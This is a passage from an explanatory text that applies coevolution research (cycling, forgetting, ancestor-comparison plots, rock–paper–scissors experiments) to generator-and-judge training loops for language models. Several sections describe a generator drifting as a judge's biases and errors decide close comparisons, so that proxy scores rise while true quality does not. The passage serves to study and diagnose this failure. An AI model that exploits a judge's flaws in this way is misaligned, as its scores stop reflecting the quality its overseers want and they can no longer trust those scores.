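But keeping the two sides engaged doesn't guarantee better results. The 2021 experiments compared a method that adjusts v automatically with one that replaces some of the leading side's best players with its worst, and does the opposite on the trailing side. The replacement method avoided disengagement in all 50 trials for 38 of the combinations of mutation rates tested, while the automatic method did so for 12. Yet the two methods found perfect players about equally often.

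### Plots of current players against their ancestors

In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a way to see cycling. After a run ends, the best player of each generation competes against the best opponent from every earlier generation, and a grid of shaded cells shows the results. Steady progress should give a smooth change in shading, with the oldest opponents losing most heavily. A regular cycle should give diagonal bands, because the current player beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones, and beats still older ones.

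Real plots seldom look like this. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) examined 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular, tartan-like patchwork. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested that interpretation.

Pairs of populations evolved to play rock–paper–scissors for 256 generations. In the first experiment, each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move, and mutation changed them slightly. The populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and the plot showed diagonal bands, which became clear after image processing.

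In the second experiment, each player was a small program that chose its next move based on its opponent's last one. A single mutation could now change a player's behaviour completely or not at all. The populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the plot looked like tartan. The third experiment used the same programs but let them reproduce at random, regardless of their scores. Its plot also looked like tartan, even though there was no selection to drive the players round a cycle.

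The grid of wins therefore couldn't distinguish an irregular cycle from random wandering, but the order of the strategies could. In the second experiment, whenever the best player in one population favoured rock, the best player in the other later came to favour paper. In the third, the moves followed no such sequence.

An engineer can apply both ideas to a generator. The log should include features such as length, format and common openings alongside the win rates, so that the engineer can check whether old styles return in the same order. A short control run that picks winners at random shows how much the grid varies without selection.

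The second experiment also links disengagement to cycling. At generation 23, one population's best player chose rock and the other's chose paper, but the losing population didn't discover scissors until generation 37. The cycle stalled in between because selection could do little until a useful mutation appeared. The same could happen to a generator that has almost stopped writing in the style it needs next, although this is an inference from a simple game.

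### Progress against whom?

A full grid for a loop with 100 saved versions requires comparing 4,950 pairs. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, made a hundredfold fewer comparisons in a similar grid by using only every tenth generation. For the 100 versions, that would leave 45 pairs. But equal gaps can hide a cycle. If a loop returns to the same style every five rounds, every tenth version will have the same style, and the loop will seem to have converged. Sampling at uneven gaps avoids this.

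The grid also shows **forgetting**, which *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) defines as losing the ability to beat some opponent. If version 40 beats version 10 but version 50 loses to it, the generator has lost an ability between versions 40 and 50. A short run of losses may be only noise, but a long one suggests that training no longer preserves that ability.

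Even a perfect record against ancestors doesn't prove general improvement. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano with simulated predators and prey. Players that trained against past champions as well as current ones became better at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to players that had trained without past champions.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past opponents) and global progress (against all possible opponents). Nobody can test against every possible opponent, so the study estimates global progress using opponents from independent runs. For a summariser, this would mean training a second copy from a different random seed and having a judge that neither loop had used compare their outputs.

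The study trained simulated predator and prey robots with four methods, ten times each. All four made global progress in the long run, but the three that kept archives sometimes regressed along the way. The most successful method, which kept no archive, trained ten robots at a time against ten opponents, tested them against all 80 opponents in the population, and kept the changed robots only if they outperformed the worst existing ones. On a scale where 1 means catching the prey immediately, its predators averaged 0.57 against the best prey from all four methods, while predators from the simplest archive method averaged 0.28. A generator loop could use the same check by holding back some prompts and opponents and accepting an update only if it also improves results on those.

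### Where a trained judge differs from an opponent

In these experiments, as in a loop with a trained judge, a score can rise or stay level whatever happens to quality. But the grid can reveal only cycling and forgetting, not drift, because paper beats rock by definition, whereas a judge can be wrong about which summary is better.

An opponent also gains when the other side loses, but a judge gains this way only if its training rewards it for rejecting the generator's work.

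The effects of ties also vary between loops. When ties stop selection in coevolution, mutation keeps changing the players, so Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, warn that populations close to the best solution are likely to get worse. In GRPO, by contrast, a tied group leaves the generator mostly unchanged. But if a loop forces the judge to choose between equal candidates, its random verdicts change the generator much as mutations do.

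### When ties lead to drift

As candidates become more alike, the judge's errors make up more of each score. In the earlier best-of-10 example, half of the winner's average proxy score of 2.2 was gold value. If the candidates converge until their gold values have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, while the error stays the same, the winner's proxy score still averages 1.57, but only 0.06 of that is gold value.

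Any consistent bias in the judge now decides many comparisons. The effect is weaker if the candidates have also become alike in the feature the judge favours. For example, a preference for longer summaries can't affect the choice between two of equal length.

Researchers have measured the first part of this link. For example, the meta-judge increasingly chose by position when scores were equal. The next part, that such choices lower the gold score over many rounds, is inferred.

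### When a remedy causes another failure

**Retraining the judge** reduces drift, but it also keeps changing what the generator is trying to satisfy, which can lead to cycling. Researchers have measured such cycles in coevolution experiments, using games where every strategy has a counter. For reward models retrained on human preferences, cycling has only been inferred. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, which is too few to rule out a slow cycle. Pooling old and new comparisons makes a cycle less likely, but if the preferences are truly circular, it produces a tie.

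Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, propose a compromise between a fixed standard and a moving one. Each player's score combines its result against a long-lasting reference player with its average result against current opponents, and the reference changes only when a new player passes a strict test. In rock–paper–scissors, this method ended with a KL divergence of 0.0005 from the equilibrium, compared with 0.088 for the same evolutionary method without a reference. An optimistic gradient method got closer, at 0.000005. The game has exact payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a player becomes the reference through a judge's mistake.

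**Keeping old opponents** prevents many cycles, as it did in Core War, but the old opponents can become too easy to beat. Suppose each version of a generator is 0.2 points better than the last on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the archive holds the previous 50 versions. The newest version then wins 94% of its comparisons against randomly chosen opponents, and it beats 36 of the 50 more than 95% of the time. If eight candidates from the newest version each face one of those 36, there is at least a two-thirds chance that all eight win and GRPO gets a tied group.

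This link is also inferred, although the shrinking gains from old rejected answers in self-rewarding training are consistent with it. The evidence for removing weak opponents as a remedy is mixed. In the predator–prey study, an archive that discarded dominated opponents did not perform significantly better than one that kept everything, but an archive filled by ten separate populations did. Variety among opponents may therefore matter more than their strength.

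**A finer scale** breaks ties, but some of the new differences are errors. If one draft deserves 0.1 points more than another and the judge's error on each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the better draft gets the higher score only 56% of the time. In measurements of single judgments, when GPT-4o's scores tied on a nine-point scale, breaking the ties with averages picked the wrong answer in up to 28% of cases. The effect of such errors over many rounds of training has only been inferred.

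GRPO can amplify such errors. If four candidates score 4.51 and four score 4.49, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 5 and 1. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.01 and −0.01, which would barely change the generator.
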